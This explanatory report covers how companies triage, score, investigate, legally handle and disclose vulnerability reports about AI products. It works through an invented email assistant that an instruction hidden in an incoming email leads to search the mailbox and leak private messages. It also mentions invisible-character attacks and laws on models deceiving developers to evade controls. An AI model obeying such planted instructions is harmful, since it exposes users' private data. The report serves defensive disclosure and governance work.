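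The protection factor can also lower a score below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a floor. OWASP's first example, an agent that attackers trick into misusing its tools, has a CVSS score of 9.4, but strong protection would reduce its overall score from 9.9 to 6.6. OWASP calls the multiplier for strong protection, 0.67, provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report results.

Neither system takes a measured success rate as an input. AIVSS adds points when an agent behaves unpredictably, even though that unpredictability may be why an attack fails six times out of seven. The team should therefore report the 14% success rate next to the score.

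### Who supplies the inputs

OWASP recommends that developers and data scientists supply the technical details, that security and compliance staff describe the existing controls, and that system owners explain how important the system is and what level of risk is acceptable. An AI security lead checks the inputs and interprets the result. Applied to the four roles and the email assistant, the division might look like this:

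| Input | Main source | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access and the victim's part (CVSS) | Application security engineer | Anyone who can send an email; the recipient must send the draft unless automatic sending is on |
| Possible loss (CVSS) | Application security engineer, with the product representative on what data customers connect | Private messages, perhaps shared files |
| Maturity of the attack | AI security specialist | A working demonstration, so $T$ is 0.97 |
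| Variable behaviour, opacity, self-modification | Model engineer | Different drafts from the same input |
| Autonomy, tools, memory | Application security engineer, with the product representative on the settings customers use | Search and drafting for everyone, automatic sending for 6,000 mailboxes |
| Strength of protection | Application security engineer, after testing | Weak until the search limit works |
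| Acceptable risk | Product representative | Whether better replies justify the remaining risk |

One product setting can change several scoring inputs. When automatic sending is off, a person approves every email, so the autonomy factor is 0. Turning it on raises the factor to 1, which can increase the AIVSS score by up to 0.97 points. The CVSS score may also rise because the attack no longer needs the recipient's help. The team should calculate separate scores for the two settings instead of averaging them.

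### A known limitation or a vulnerability?

Finders and vendors can agree on what a model does and still disagree about whether that behavior is a vulnerability. In one case, security researchers Boucher and Anderson told several companies that an attacker could target their commercial language models with a single imperceptible change to a text's encoding, such as a character that software reads but people can't see. Piao and colleagues report that the two received little response and that most of the providers didn't fix the problem at the time.

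The finders had a strong argument that the company running the model is in a much better position to act than a user, who can't guard against a character she can't see. If the same weakness affects several vendors and most of them do nothing, customers can't escape it by switching products.

A vendor could answer that the behaviour is a limitation of the technology. Vendors have since made similar arguments in their policies. OpenAI wrote that some model problems need significant research and a broader approach, and GitHub says it accepts some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability. Filtering invisible characters involves this trade-off, because some writing systems need them and removing them all would damage legitimate text. A vendor may also hesitate to accept a report if this implies a promise to fix something nobody knows how to fix.

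With the email assistant, the product representative could truthfully say that language models sometimes follow instructions in the text they read. The researcher could reply that the company chose to let such a model search the whole mailbox and send what it found. The representative's point helps explain the leak but doesn't make it acceptable. The researcher has the better argument because the company can prevent the harm without changing the model. The representative would have the better argument if the only harm were a strange answer in the user's own session and the company had never promised to prevent it.

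### Accepting the remaining risk

A company doesn't have to repair every vulnerability, and the product representative, who understands the business, should help decide which risks to accept. But the representative also wants the product to launch on time, and could call a leak expected behaviour, forget to mention a second product that uses the same search, or insist that the protection is strong. In OWASP's example, changing the protection factor from weak to strong would lower the severity score from 7.1 (high) to 4.7 (medium). OWASP therefore tells assessors to assume weak protection unless somebody can show that the controls work.

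There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Piao and colleagues suggest that many AI vendors have no reporting channel because young companies put growth ahead of security processes, but this is their interpretation. They studied published policies, which don't show who asked for an exclusion or whether a launch was at stake.

Without the product representative, the engineers might shut down the assistant for 200,000 mailboxes when only 6,000 needed urgent protection, or repair it but miss the support-desk product. They might also enforce a rule that makes the assistant useless to the recruitment firm. Most of what he contributes is factual, and colleagues can check it against usage logs, customer settings and the list of products that call the model. His opinion about acceptable risk is harder to check, so the team should record it separately from the facts and the score.

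OWASP suggests limiting the conflict of interest by dividing decisions between two groups. A product leader or similar business owner sits on the senior board that decides which kinds of agent the company may use. A separate committee, with suggested members from security, privacy, compliance and engineering, classifies the risk of each system. OWASP offers no evidence that this produces better decisions, and a small company may not have enough people for two committees. A small company can still write its rules before a report arrives, so that nobody has to define "expected behaviour" a week before a launch.

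When the company accepts a risk, it should record who accepted it, the attack's measured success rate, the products affected, the control it is relying on and what would reopen the decision. OWASP recommends a new assessment when new attack techniques appear and after changes such as a new model, tool, memory store or outside connection. The company might accept the email assistant's leak for customers who have automatic sending off, because they can read each draft first. That decision would no longer hold if a later release turned automatic sending on by default.

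## What does the legal representative contribute to disclosure?

The legal representative works out who must be told about a vulnerability, how soon, and what the company can truthfully publish. A company may have to tell a regulator or its customers about a risk even if it has decided to accept that risk. The representative does part of this work before any report arrives, because researchers want to know the rules before they start testing.

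### Protecting the finder

The researcher who found the email assistant's leak made the product reveal messages it should have kept private. If she tested on her own mailbox, she probably harmed nobody, though she may have breached the terms of service. She may have broken the law if she used a colleague's mailbox without permission. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its published rules.

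The promise binds only the company that makes it. Prosecutors can still act against the researcher, and so can customers whose data she sees and, if the company rents its model, the supplier. Every attack on the assistant sends hostile text to the supplier's model, which the supplier's terms may forbid. The legal representative can ask the supplier to permit such tests, or warn researchers that the company can't give permission on the supplier's behalf. The promise should also cover the researcher's account, because an automatic abuse filter could suspend it during a test even if nobody sues her.

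US copyright law exempts some research on protected systems, but Longpre and colleagues describe the exemptions as limited and consider safe harbours essential. Only three of the 12 reporting systems they compared accept anonymous reports, so most finders have to give their names before they know how the company will react.

### Evidence that is risky to keep

The researcher's screenshot may contain somebody's private email. The legal representative decides who may open it, how long the company keeps it and whether to ask the researcher to delete her copy. Deleting every copy immediately would be safest for the person in the email, but the company may need the evidence for a regulator or a lawsuit. One workable compromise is to give the engineers a version with the personal text redacted, restrict access to the original and set a date for deleting it.

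If the engineer's own test exposes a real customer's data, the legal representative has a second problem, because the test may count as a data breach that the company must report. The specialist's planted strings avoid this risk, which is a good legal reason to use them.

An image model may produce child sexual abuse material, and in many places possessing or sending it is a crime whatever the motive. A tester who follows the usual routine of reproducing the behaviour 50 times and saving every output could therefore commit a crime. Longpre and colleagues found guidance on such material in only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, although Google also sends researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. The legal representative should make sure that the company's reporting form includes a question about such material before anyone can attach a file, and that staff know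 which authority to contact and don't try to repeat the result.

### Contracts with suppliers and customers

A company that rents its model may depend on the supplier for facts it must report within a day. The contract should require the supplier to answer security questions quickly, keep logs for a stated period and announce changes to the model. It should also let the company share what it learns with other affected vendors and with a coordinator such as CERT/CC. A standard confidentiality clause could otherwise stop the company from explaining where the fault lies.

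Customer contracts can create duties that no statute imposes. A business customer's contract may require notice of any "security incident" within 48 hours and define the term broadly enough to include a leak that nobody has exploited. Mayer Brown's *Responding to AI Incidents*, a law firm's presentation, points out that how a company categorises an AI problem can determine whether regulatory or contractual duties apply. An engineer who labels a ticket "security incident" may not realise that the term has a contractual meaning. Labelling it "unexpected output" wouldn't remove the duty if the facts fit the definition, so the legal representative should give the team the contractual definitions in advance.

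### Keeping the investigation confidential

In the United States, legal privilege protects communications between a company and its lawyers if they were made to get legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and sending an engineering report through a lawyer doesn't automatically make it privileged. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it an outside firm's report on the bank's 2019 data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons.

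The team should therefore assume that an opponent may read its test logs and root-cause analysis. The legal representative can keep legal advice in a separate document and ask engineers not to guess about blame. The representative should not tell engineers to write nothing down, because they need exact records to repeat the attack and test the repair.

### Notification laws in December 2026

Four laws come up often in this field. Two apply to developers of very large models, a third will apply to them from January, and the fourth covers almost any maker of connected products.

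| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: exploited vulnerability | Manufacturers of products with digital elements on the EU market | Becoming aware that an attacker has exploited the vulnerability | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
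| EU Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | The same manufacturers | Becoming aware of a severe incident that affects the product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report one month after the 72-hour notification | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm | Yes, since 2 August 2025 |
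| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No, from 1 January 2027 |

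Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), sets out the Act's reporting duties. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

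New York's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law. They are unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

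Summaries of these laws can mislead a smaller developer into thinking it doesn't have to report safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, wrote that SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes New York's law as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The statutes require every frontier developer to report incidents, as the California text reproduced by CounselStack and the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) show. The revenue test applies to other duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

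New York had opened its registration portal by late November, and its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Neither step makes the reporting duty take effect earlier.

### Why the engineers' findings start the clock

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that learns of a serious weakness may not have to report it to the authorities. A vulnerability counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker used it without the system owner's permission. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* confirms that a newly discovered weakness with no sign of malicious use doesn't trigger the duty by itself. Recital 68 of the Act also exempts vulnerabilities found in good-faith testing. The specialist's seven leaks in 50 runs and the engineer's full attack on a test mailbox therefore create no duty to notify.

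The company must, however, send an early warning within 24 hours if the application security engineer finds in the mail logs that a stranger sent the hidden instruction to 40 customers with automatic sending switched on, and that six of the replies contained other people's messages. The specialist also has to check whether the six "leaked" messages are real, because if the assistant invented them all, no customer's data got out.

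According to Jones Day's (2026) summary of the European Commission's guidance, the 24 hours start when the manufacturer has a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment, which may be after the first complaint. The company must make that assessment as soon as possible. A complaint, a distributor's warning or a press report can all provide the necessary knowledge, as Addleshaw Goddard notes, so a company can't postpone the deadline by leaving a customer's email unread.

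The other roles supply much of what goes into the form. The early warning lists the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available, and the product representative can usually provide these. The 72-hour notification describes the general nature of the weakness and the attack, what the company has done and what users can do. The final report adds the severity, the impact, any information about the attacker and details of the repair. Turning off automatic sending is probably a "mitigating measure", so the final report would be due 14 days later, even if the search limit was still weeks from release.

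Some reporting duties apply before any harm occurs. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a severe incident includes one that is capable of weakening a product's protection of important data, such as an attacker getting into the channel that delivers updates. In California and New York, a model's deception of its developer can be reportable if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The AI security specialist and the model engineer assess whether the deception meets these conditions. The 24-hour duty in both states also concerns an imminent risk, but it applies only after a critical safety incident.

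The email assistant's maker rents its model, so the two state laws and Article 55 don't apply to it, but data protection law probably does. If six customers' messages reached a stranger, that would be a personal data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The business customers who control the mailboxes would normally have 72 hours to notify their data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The maker would have to tell those customers about the breach without undue delay.

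An awkward side effect of the Cyber Resilience Act's trigger is that a company that keeps detailed logs will discover more attacks and file more reports than one that deletes its logs after a week. The legal representative should not conclude that keeping fewer logs is safer, because customers and courts may later ask why the company couldn't tell what had happened.

### Which parts of an AI product the Cyber Resilience Act covers

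The Act covers downloadable apps. It also covers the remote services those apps need if the manufacturer designed the services or had them designed under its responsibility. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of an insurer whose phone app runs on Amazon's cloud. The insurer would have to report an attack on the app but not one on Amazon's general infrastructure.

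By the same reasoning, if the email assistant has a phone app, the company's own search service is part of the product, but a standard model rented from a supplier probably isn't. A hidden instruction that makes the model misuse the search involves both. The company would be unwise to treat it as the supplier's problem, because the company's own search and sending software gave the attacker the data. A version available only as a website may fall outside the Act altogether, so the legal representative should settle which products and components the Act covers before an attack. The reporting duty also applies to products that were on the market before September 2026.

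The company also has paperwork to do before it reports a vulnerability. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the reporting portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer has to choose the right national response team to notify, generally the one in the country where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. A notification sent to the wrong team may be invalid, and the company would have to resubmit it with the deadline still running. The first release has no interface for automatic filing, so someone with a registered account has to type the report into a web form, possibly on a weekend.

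### When one flaw affects several vendors

If the hidden instruction also works on two rival assistants built on the same model, the researcher should tell all three companies and the model's supplier. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, so she usually has to tell each company herself. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

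FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting system that grew out of a comparison of existing forms. With those forms, finders have to choose between a short report that developers can't use and a long one they may never finish. In FLARE-AI, the finder first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a finder who wants to give more detail can fill in up to 30, including the version and access details that developers said they needed. The finder can download the resulting machine-readable report without storing it on FLARE-AI's server, and chooses who should receive it.

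When Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tried prototypes on flaws they had already found, and the designers then changed confusing terms. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

CERT/CC is one of the organisations FLARE-AI connects to. Carnegie Mellon University says that CERT/CC and the university's AI security team will review each report that arrives through FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. The two teams can also look for the same weakness in products the finder never tested and publish a vulnerability note, a public notice that covers all the affected vendors.

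Several years ago, Dempsey and Grotto argued in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* that existing disclosure policy should extend to AI, partly because many organisations adopting AI were unaware of its weaknesses. In 2024, CERT/CC published a paper on lessons from coordinating vulnerabilities in machine-learning systems. Longpre and colleagues cite it as a sign that coordinators had begun to fit AI into their existing workflows. They add that AI still fits badly in some ways, because a model may have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, and users of a hosted service often can't see which version they used.

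The legal representative negotiates the terms on which the vendors keep the vulnerability confidential until an agreed date. Those terms should list the people who may know and specify what happens if one vendor refuses to act, if the details leak or if attacks begin. The vendors also have different needs. One that runs its assistant entirely on its own servers can fix it overnight without anyone noticing, while another has to send out an app update, which an attacker can compare with the old version to find the weakness. If the first vendor publishes as soon as it has finished, it exposes the second vendor's customers. Once a manufacturer knows that a vulnerability in its product is being exploited, the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to notify the authorities, whatever date the vendors have agreed.

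### Who assigns a CVE number

A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue, so that vendors, customers and security tools can all refer to it the same way. CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, each within its own area. Many large vendors are authorities for their own products, and CERT/CC can assign numbers in the cases it coordinates. MITRE handles disputes.

AI flaws qualify for CVE numbers on much the same terms as other flaws. The CVE programme's rules require a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a numbering authority may not reject a flaw merely because it involves AI or a cloud service. EchoLeak received a number even though Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, and the command-execution flaws in Claude Code and Cursor also received numbers. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVEs related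 to machine learning, but that count must be either out of date or based on a much narrower definition.

The email assistant's leak should qualify because it breaches confidentiality. An unfair lending model doesn't belong in the catalogue because it involves no attacker and no breached security property. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The security property that failed is obvious when a jailbreak makes an agent run a forbidden command, but hard to name when the only result is text that the developer wanted the model to withhold from that same user.

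Root-cause analysis can affect how many numbers a problem gets, because the programme generally counts vulnerabilities separately if vendors can fix them independently. If three assistants leak because of one faulty component from the supplier, one number may cover them all. If each company instead gave its own search too much access, there are three vulnerabilities, even though the attack is similar. The engineers may not know which is the case when the first vendor asks for a number, so the record may need correcting later.

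### What an advisory can say about a hosted model

An advisory for installed software can identify the vulnerable versions, such as Claude Code versions before 2.0.72. Customers of a hosted assistant usually have no version number to check, and the vulnerable version may no longer exist by the time they read about it.

| Customer's question | Installed software | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Was I affected? | Compare the installed version with the list | Check the dates, product, access channel and settings |
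| What must I do? | Install the update | Perhaps nothing, or change a setting and review what the system sent during those dates |
| How do I know it is fixed? | Test the old and new versions | Rely mainly on the vendor's retest, ideally with the number of runs |
| Could it come back? | Watch for new versions | Rely on the vendor to repeat the test after each change of model |

The dates in an advisory can be hard to establish. The company knows when it limited the search, but if the attack stopped working because the supplier changed the model without notice, people outside the supplier may not know when or why. The company can still truthfully report that the attack worked in tests on 3 October and failed in 50 attempts on 20 October. It shouldn't say that the supplier fixed the weakness, because the attack may still work with different wording.

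The legal representative checks each sentence of the advisory against the evidence. A company whose logs begin on 12 September can say "our logs since 12 September show no such replies", but not "No customer was affected". "Fixed" is accurate for the search limit if the engineer has tested it, but not for a filter that deletes only the researcher's hidden sentence. Removing every firm statement to avoid liability would also harm customers, who would not know whether to search their sent mail. Recording dates and model identifiers during the work makes a precise advisory possible, since few companies can reconstruct them months later.

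### Publishing before there is a complete repair

Vendors ordinarily ask finders to wait until a fix is ready before disclosing a flaw, which for prompt injection could mean waiting indefinitely. Mayer Brown warns that fixing the issue behind one prompt injection incident doesn't necessarily prevent the next, and David C doubts that a complete fix will ever exist. This leaves open how long a company may reasonably keep quiet about a weakness it can only reduce.

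The case for delaying disclosure is strongest in the first weeks. Many conventional software bugs take considerable skill to exploit, but a published prompt injection may be an English sentence that anyone can paste into an email. Other vendors with the same weakness may not have heard of it yet. A short delay also lets the company switch off automatic sending for the 6,000 exposed mailboxes before the flaw becomes public.

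But customers can't protect themselves from a risk nobody has told them about, and other attackers may find the same sentence on their own. Publicity also seems to make vendors act. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues in which disclosure greatly accelerated the release of patches. That study covered ordinary software that could be patched, so it is weaker evidence about flaws that vendors can't fully repair. It may still apply to partial measures such as limiting the search, which the vendor could build in a few weeks if it had a reason to hurry.

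Existing deadlines vary. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT gave OpenAI 90 days, while CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days whether or not the vendors have a patch. EchoLeak took about five months from report to advisory. For a weakness with no complete repair, a fixed date works better than "when it is fixed", which may never happen.

The company can also disclose the problem in stages. It could first tell customers that outside emails can make the assistant reveal other messages, that automatic sending is off, and that they should read every draft before sending it. It could hold back the exact wording of the attack, which is the part attackers could copy most easily, until the search limit is in place and the other vendors have had time to respond. Even a vague advisory shows attackers where to look, and customers can't test their own systems without the details,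 but the early warning gives customers a way to protect themselves.

Manufacturers have much less choice about disclosure once a vulnerability is being exploited. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of the exploitation must inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the harm. If it doesn't do so in time, the national response team may inform them instead. The manufacturer can mark its notification to the response team as sensitive, and in exceptional circumstances the team may delay passing it to other countries, but the manufacturer must still warn its users.

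The finder may publish anyway. Nine of the 12 reporting systems allow public disclosure, but only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the finder has already published or is about to. A company should ask this on its own form, since a researcher with a conference talk scheduled has in effect set the disclosure date. Threatening her would put the safe harbour in doubt and probably discourage future reports. The legal representative can instead offer her a firm date, regular updates on the fix and credit in the advisory.

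## Where do the roles overlap, and who decides when they disagree?

The legal representative can't promise the researcher a publication date until someone has decided whether the leak is real, how serious it is and whether the repair works. At least two roles could claim each of those decisions. Companies often settle who decides in advance with a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible for each task (does the work), accountable (has the final say), consulted and informed. CoSAI and OWASP have each published an example, and the two differ most on who investigates.

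### Two published charts

CoSAI's example covers five tasks and four roles. The example in OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) has a row for each of nine roles, so the table below rearranges it by task.

| Task | CoSAI | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | AI/ML engineer responsible, incident commander accountable | No row |
| Investigate | AI/ML engineer responsible and accountable, commander consulted | Incident response handles forensics and root-cause analysis, security lead accountable; data scientists test the model's behaviour, AI engineering lead accountable |
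| Take a model offline or roll it back | AI/ML engineer responsible, commander accountable, legal consulted | Deployment staff responsible, engineering lead accountable, legal informed |
| Communicate outside the company | Communications responsible, legal accountable, commander consulted, engineer informed | Legal handles breach reporting, general counsel accountable; no row for other public statements |
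| Write the post-mortem | AI/ML engineer responsible, commander accountable, legal and communications consulted | No row |
| Weigh business impact and lost functions | No row | Product owner responsible, business unit lead accountable |
| Design safeguards and detection tools | No row | Security engineer responsible, chief information security officer accountable |
| Validate the model and connect it to applications | No row | AI engineering lead responsible, chief information security officer accountable |
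| Supply a patch for outside components | No row | Supplier responsible, supplier's contact accountable |
| Oversee risk and supply-chain policy | No row | Chief information security officer responsible, board or chief executive accountable |

CoSAI's chart gives the AI/ML engineer both the investigation and the final say on it, while the incident commander, who directs the response, only advises. This saves time when the fault lies in the model, because the engineer can replay the failure and change the instructions without waiting for anyone. But the email assistant's leak also depends on what its search can read and what its sending software lets through, and someone who works on models may not think to test either. The engineer may also have helped build the system, and nobody else in the chart could overrule a finding that nothing was wrong.

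The chart has no column for a security engineer or a product owner, although CoSAI's list of team members includes security analysts and business stakeholders. A company that copied the chart unchanged would have security expertise in the investigation only if the commander or the engineer happened to have it. Nobody would be assigned to work out how a shutdown would affect customers. CoSAI tells companies to adapt the example, and they could start by adding those two columns.

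OWASP's choice suits a stolen key or a search with too much access, because incident responders know how to trace both. They are less likely to be able to explain a fault that a model learned. Data scientists are responsible for the tests that could explain it, and they answer to a different manager. Under the chart, data scientists consult or inform quality assurance, compliance and DevOps, while responders consult or inform data engineering, AI engineering and executives. If both groups followed the chart exactly, the data scientists could discover that a leak had worsened after a model update without telling the responders looking for its cause.

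OWASP also gives two answers on who may withdraw a model. In the chart, deployment staff handle rollback under the engineering lead. In the guide's list of response roles, a model governance lead decides whether a rollback or emergency shutdown is justified. The two are compatible if one person decides and the others carry out the decision, but a company should settle this in advance, since only one of them may be reachable during an incident. CoSAI divides the roles more clearly, with the commander deciding after consulting legal and the engineer carrying out the decision.

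The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, which Virginia's data governance office (ODGA) wrote for public agencies, offers a third arrangement. The owner of the AI system leads the investigation and sets the severity. The security office conducts the technical investigation, an AI engineer analyses the model, and legal counsel reviews notices. The team that meets within four hours consists of the system owner, a data governance officer, IT security and legal, so the AI engineer may join late.

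Under this arrangement, the person who chooses the rating is perhaps the one with the most to lose from a critical one. Virginia ODGA limits that person's discretion with sample conditions. Exposing the personal information of at least 100 people to an unauthorised AI system is critical, 10 to 99 people is high, and fewer than 10 is medium. Colleagues can easily check a count like this, but the rating is the same whether the information exposed is one person's medical file or one person's lunch invitation.

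### Do machine-learning staff see security as their job?

CoSAI's chart works only if the engineers who build models can also investigate attacks on them, and interview studies give some reason to doubt that they can. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. The first, of 28 organisations, found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. The second, of 72 participants, found that practitioners knew little about security and privacy threats because functionality came first. OWASP's choice wouldn't solve the problem by itself, since the first study found that incident responders lacked the same skills.

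*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022) reports that practitioners often confused machine-learning security with threats and defences not directly related to machine learning. An engineer who made that mistake might call the email assistant safe because it encrypts its connections.

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) identifies three main reasons why companies didn't defend their models against attack. Practitioners had little institutional motivation or educational material, they couldn't adequately assess the risk, and their organisations' structures and goals favoured other work. Putting an engineer's name in a chart might help with the last of these, if the engineer's manager also allows time for the work.

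Interviews show how people explain their work, which is weaker evidence than records of failed investigations. The older studies also predate most of today's AI agents, and an engineer building agents in 2026 has probably heard of prompt injection. *Comparative Insights* includes new interviews with industry professionals, partly to test whether concern about attacks depends on a person's background in security, machine learning or privacy. If it does, colleagues from different backgrounds could disagree about whether the same report is urgent or trivial.

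Sometimes nobody takes responsibility for security. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) observes that developers often leave it to the model by giving ambiguous instructions, or to end users who can't fully assess the risks.

There is little evidence on whether a written procedure fixes this. In January 2026, Tuscano and Pagna Disso published a response framework for generative AI, with a playbook for six recurring kinds of incident. They evaluated it using simulated scenarios and reviews by AI security practitioners. Raters agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88), the framework scored 86.4 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and incidents took less time to resolve than under baseline procedures. These results are encouraging, but none of the three measures shows whether people knew who should decide.

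### Security incident, AI incident or both

A report also has to reach the right team before anyone can decide what to do about it. *Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw's presentation from Google's Trust & Safety group, separates security incidents from AI incidents. A cybersecurity incident threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability and can affect any product. An AI incident concerns the model's output and logic, as when a chatbot invents a fact. Kumakaw adds a category for cybersecurity incidents with an AI connection, such as prompt injection and data theft through email tools.

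The email assistant's leak fits that added category, so it belongs with the security team, which will need help from people who know models. An invented refund policy would go to whoever handles the product's ordinary behaviour.

Early signs can be ambiguous, though. OWASP lists a mismatched checksum on a model file both as a sign of an AI compromise and as a sign of an ordinary cyber compromise. (A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and a mismatch shows that the file has changed.) A screenshot of a strange draft could likewise show a leak or a hallucination. It makes sense to send ambiguous reports to security first, because a hallucination in the security queue wastes an hour, while a leak in the product-feedback queue may go unread for weeks.

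Kumakaw also recommends a "single-threaded owner", one person who leads the response, sets priorities and coordinates the teams. For a vulnerability report, this could be a case lead from the PSIRT. The case lead has to know who decides each question and when to ask a senior manager, but doesn't need to be the best engineer.

### Four decisions and their owners

No published test shows who should make each decision, so the allocation below is a proposal based on the charts and on the evidence each role has.

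The first overlap is in reproducing the attack, which both the AI security specialist and the application security engineer do. Their results can differ even if neither makes a mistake, because at a 14% success rate, three attempts in a row would all fail 64% of the time. The specialist runs enough trials to allow for this, so she should decide whether the team has reproduced the behaviour. The engineer can challenge the set-up, for example if the test mailbox has permissions that customers' mailboxes lack. Reports that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as the malicious file name in Claude Code, can go straight to the engineer.

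The cause is harder to assign, because the application security engineer and the model engineer may each look mainly at the part they know, or blame the part the other maintains. A similar dispute exists between companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which collects expert opinion over several rounds. One of its 272 experts described a consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities, but objected that the weakness is in the whole AI system, so whoever deploys the model has to manage it.

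That objection applies to the email assistant, whose maker gave the search too much access. Even so, the model engineer should decide what the team records as the cause, because he runs the tests that remove and restore the failure. He shouldn't be able to delay a repair that already prevents the harm. The specialist should repeat the test that the engineer bases his decision on, since the engineer may be judging his own work.

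The application security engineer should set the severity rating for each report, because she knows which boundaries the attack crossed. The product representative should supply the user numbers and settings, and the specialist can check the inputs. CoSAI's second RACI chart, for writing response playbooks, makes product managers accountable for defining severity, impact and priority, while security operations staff do the work. That is reasonable for a general scale, because product managers know which services the business depends on, but for a single report it gives the final say to someone who may have a launch to protect.

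OWASP's rule for incidents also leaves less room for bargaining. The team scores each kind of impact from 1 to 4, and the highest score becomes the overall severity. In OWASP's example, a data score of 4 makes an incident critical even though the functional score is only 2, so a low score in one area can't offset a serious leak. OWASP's sample target for a critical incident allows less than 15 minutes for the first containment step. A product representative who thinks the response would do too much damage should be able to ask a senior business owner to accept the risk in writing, but not to change the rating.

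Publication involves security, product and legal. CoSAI makes legal accountable for external communications and only informs the AI/ML engineer. The legal representative should own the decision because it depends on reporting duties and on agreements with the finder and other vendors. But informing the engineers isn't enough, because only they can tell whether the vulnerability is fixed. Someone with the evidence should confirm each factual sentence, and the product representative should confirm which products it covers. To keep caution from delaying publication indefinitely, the planned date should stand unless the legal representative gives a written reason for moving it and the case lead agrees.

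Each owner needs to leave a record for the next person. OWASP's internal reporting template has 12 fields, including the affected system, its impact, the cause and the actions taken. It has no separate field for who made a decision or what evidence they used, so a team would have to add both.

| Overlap | Proposed owner | Handover record |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | AI security specialist | Versions and settings, successes and total runs, control runs, proof that the leaked data was real |
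| Cause | Model engineer | What removed the failure, what happened after restoring it, variants tried, what remains unexplained |
| Severity | Application security engineer | A rating for each product setting, the inputs and who supplied them, any objection |
| Publication | Legal representative | Final text, who confirmed each claim, publication date, details withheld and until when |

The team may not have the evidence for such a record. AI systems often keep few logs, delete them early and anonymise inputs to protect privacy. Microsoft points out that these defaults make it harder to establish what a user saw or what data the model accessed, so the legal representative and the engineers need to agree on what the product may log before a report arrives.

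### The email-assistant report from intake to advisory

In the invented case, the researcher's report arrives on 1 October. The case lead asks her which version and settings she tested and whether she plans to publish. She replies that she is giving a conference talk on 30 November. The legal representative confirms that the safe harbour covers her test. He also finds a colleague's private message in her screenshot and gives the engineers a redacted copy.

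On 3 October, the AI security specialist gets seven disclosures in 50 attack runs and none in 50 control runs. She records the behaviour as reproduced and passes her saved inputs to both engineers.

Two days later, the application security engineer gives the sending software ten manually written drafts that contain planted strings, and it sends all ten. She then runs the full attack with automatic sending on until a planted string reaches her outside mailbox. She searches the company's mail logs, which go back to 12 September, for hidden instructions and for replies that quote messages the addressee never received, and finds neither. The legal representative concludes that the company has no evidence of exploitation, so the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting period hasn't started.

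The product representative supplies the user numbers and reminds the team that the recruitment firm depends on the wider search. He also finds the same search in the company's support-desk product, which the researcher never tested.

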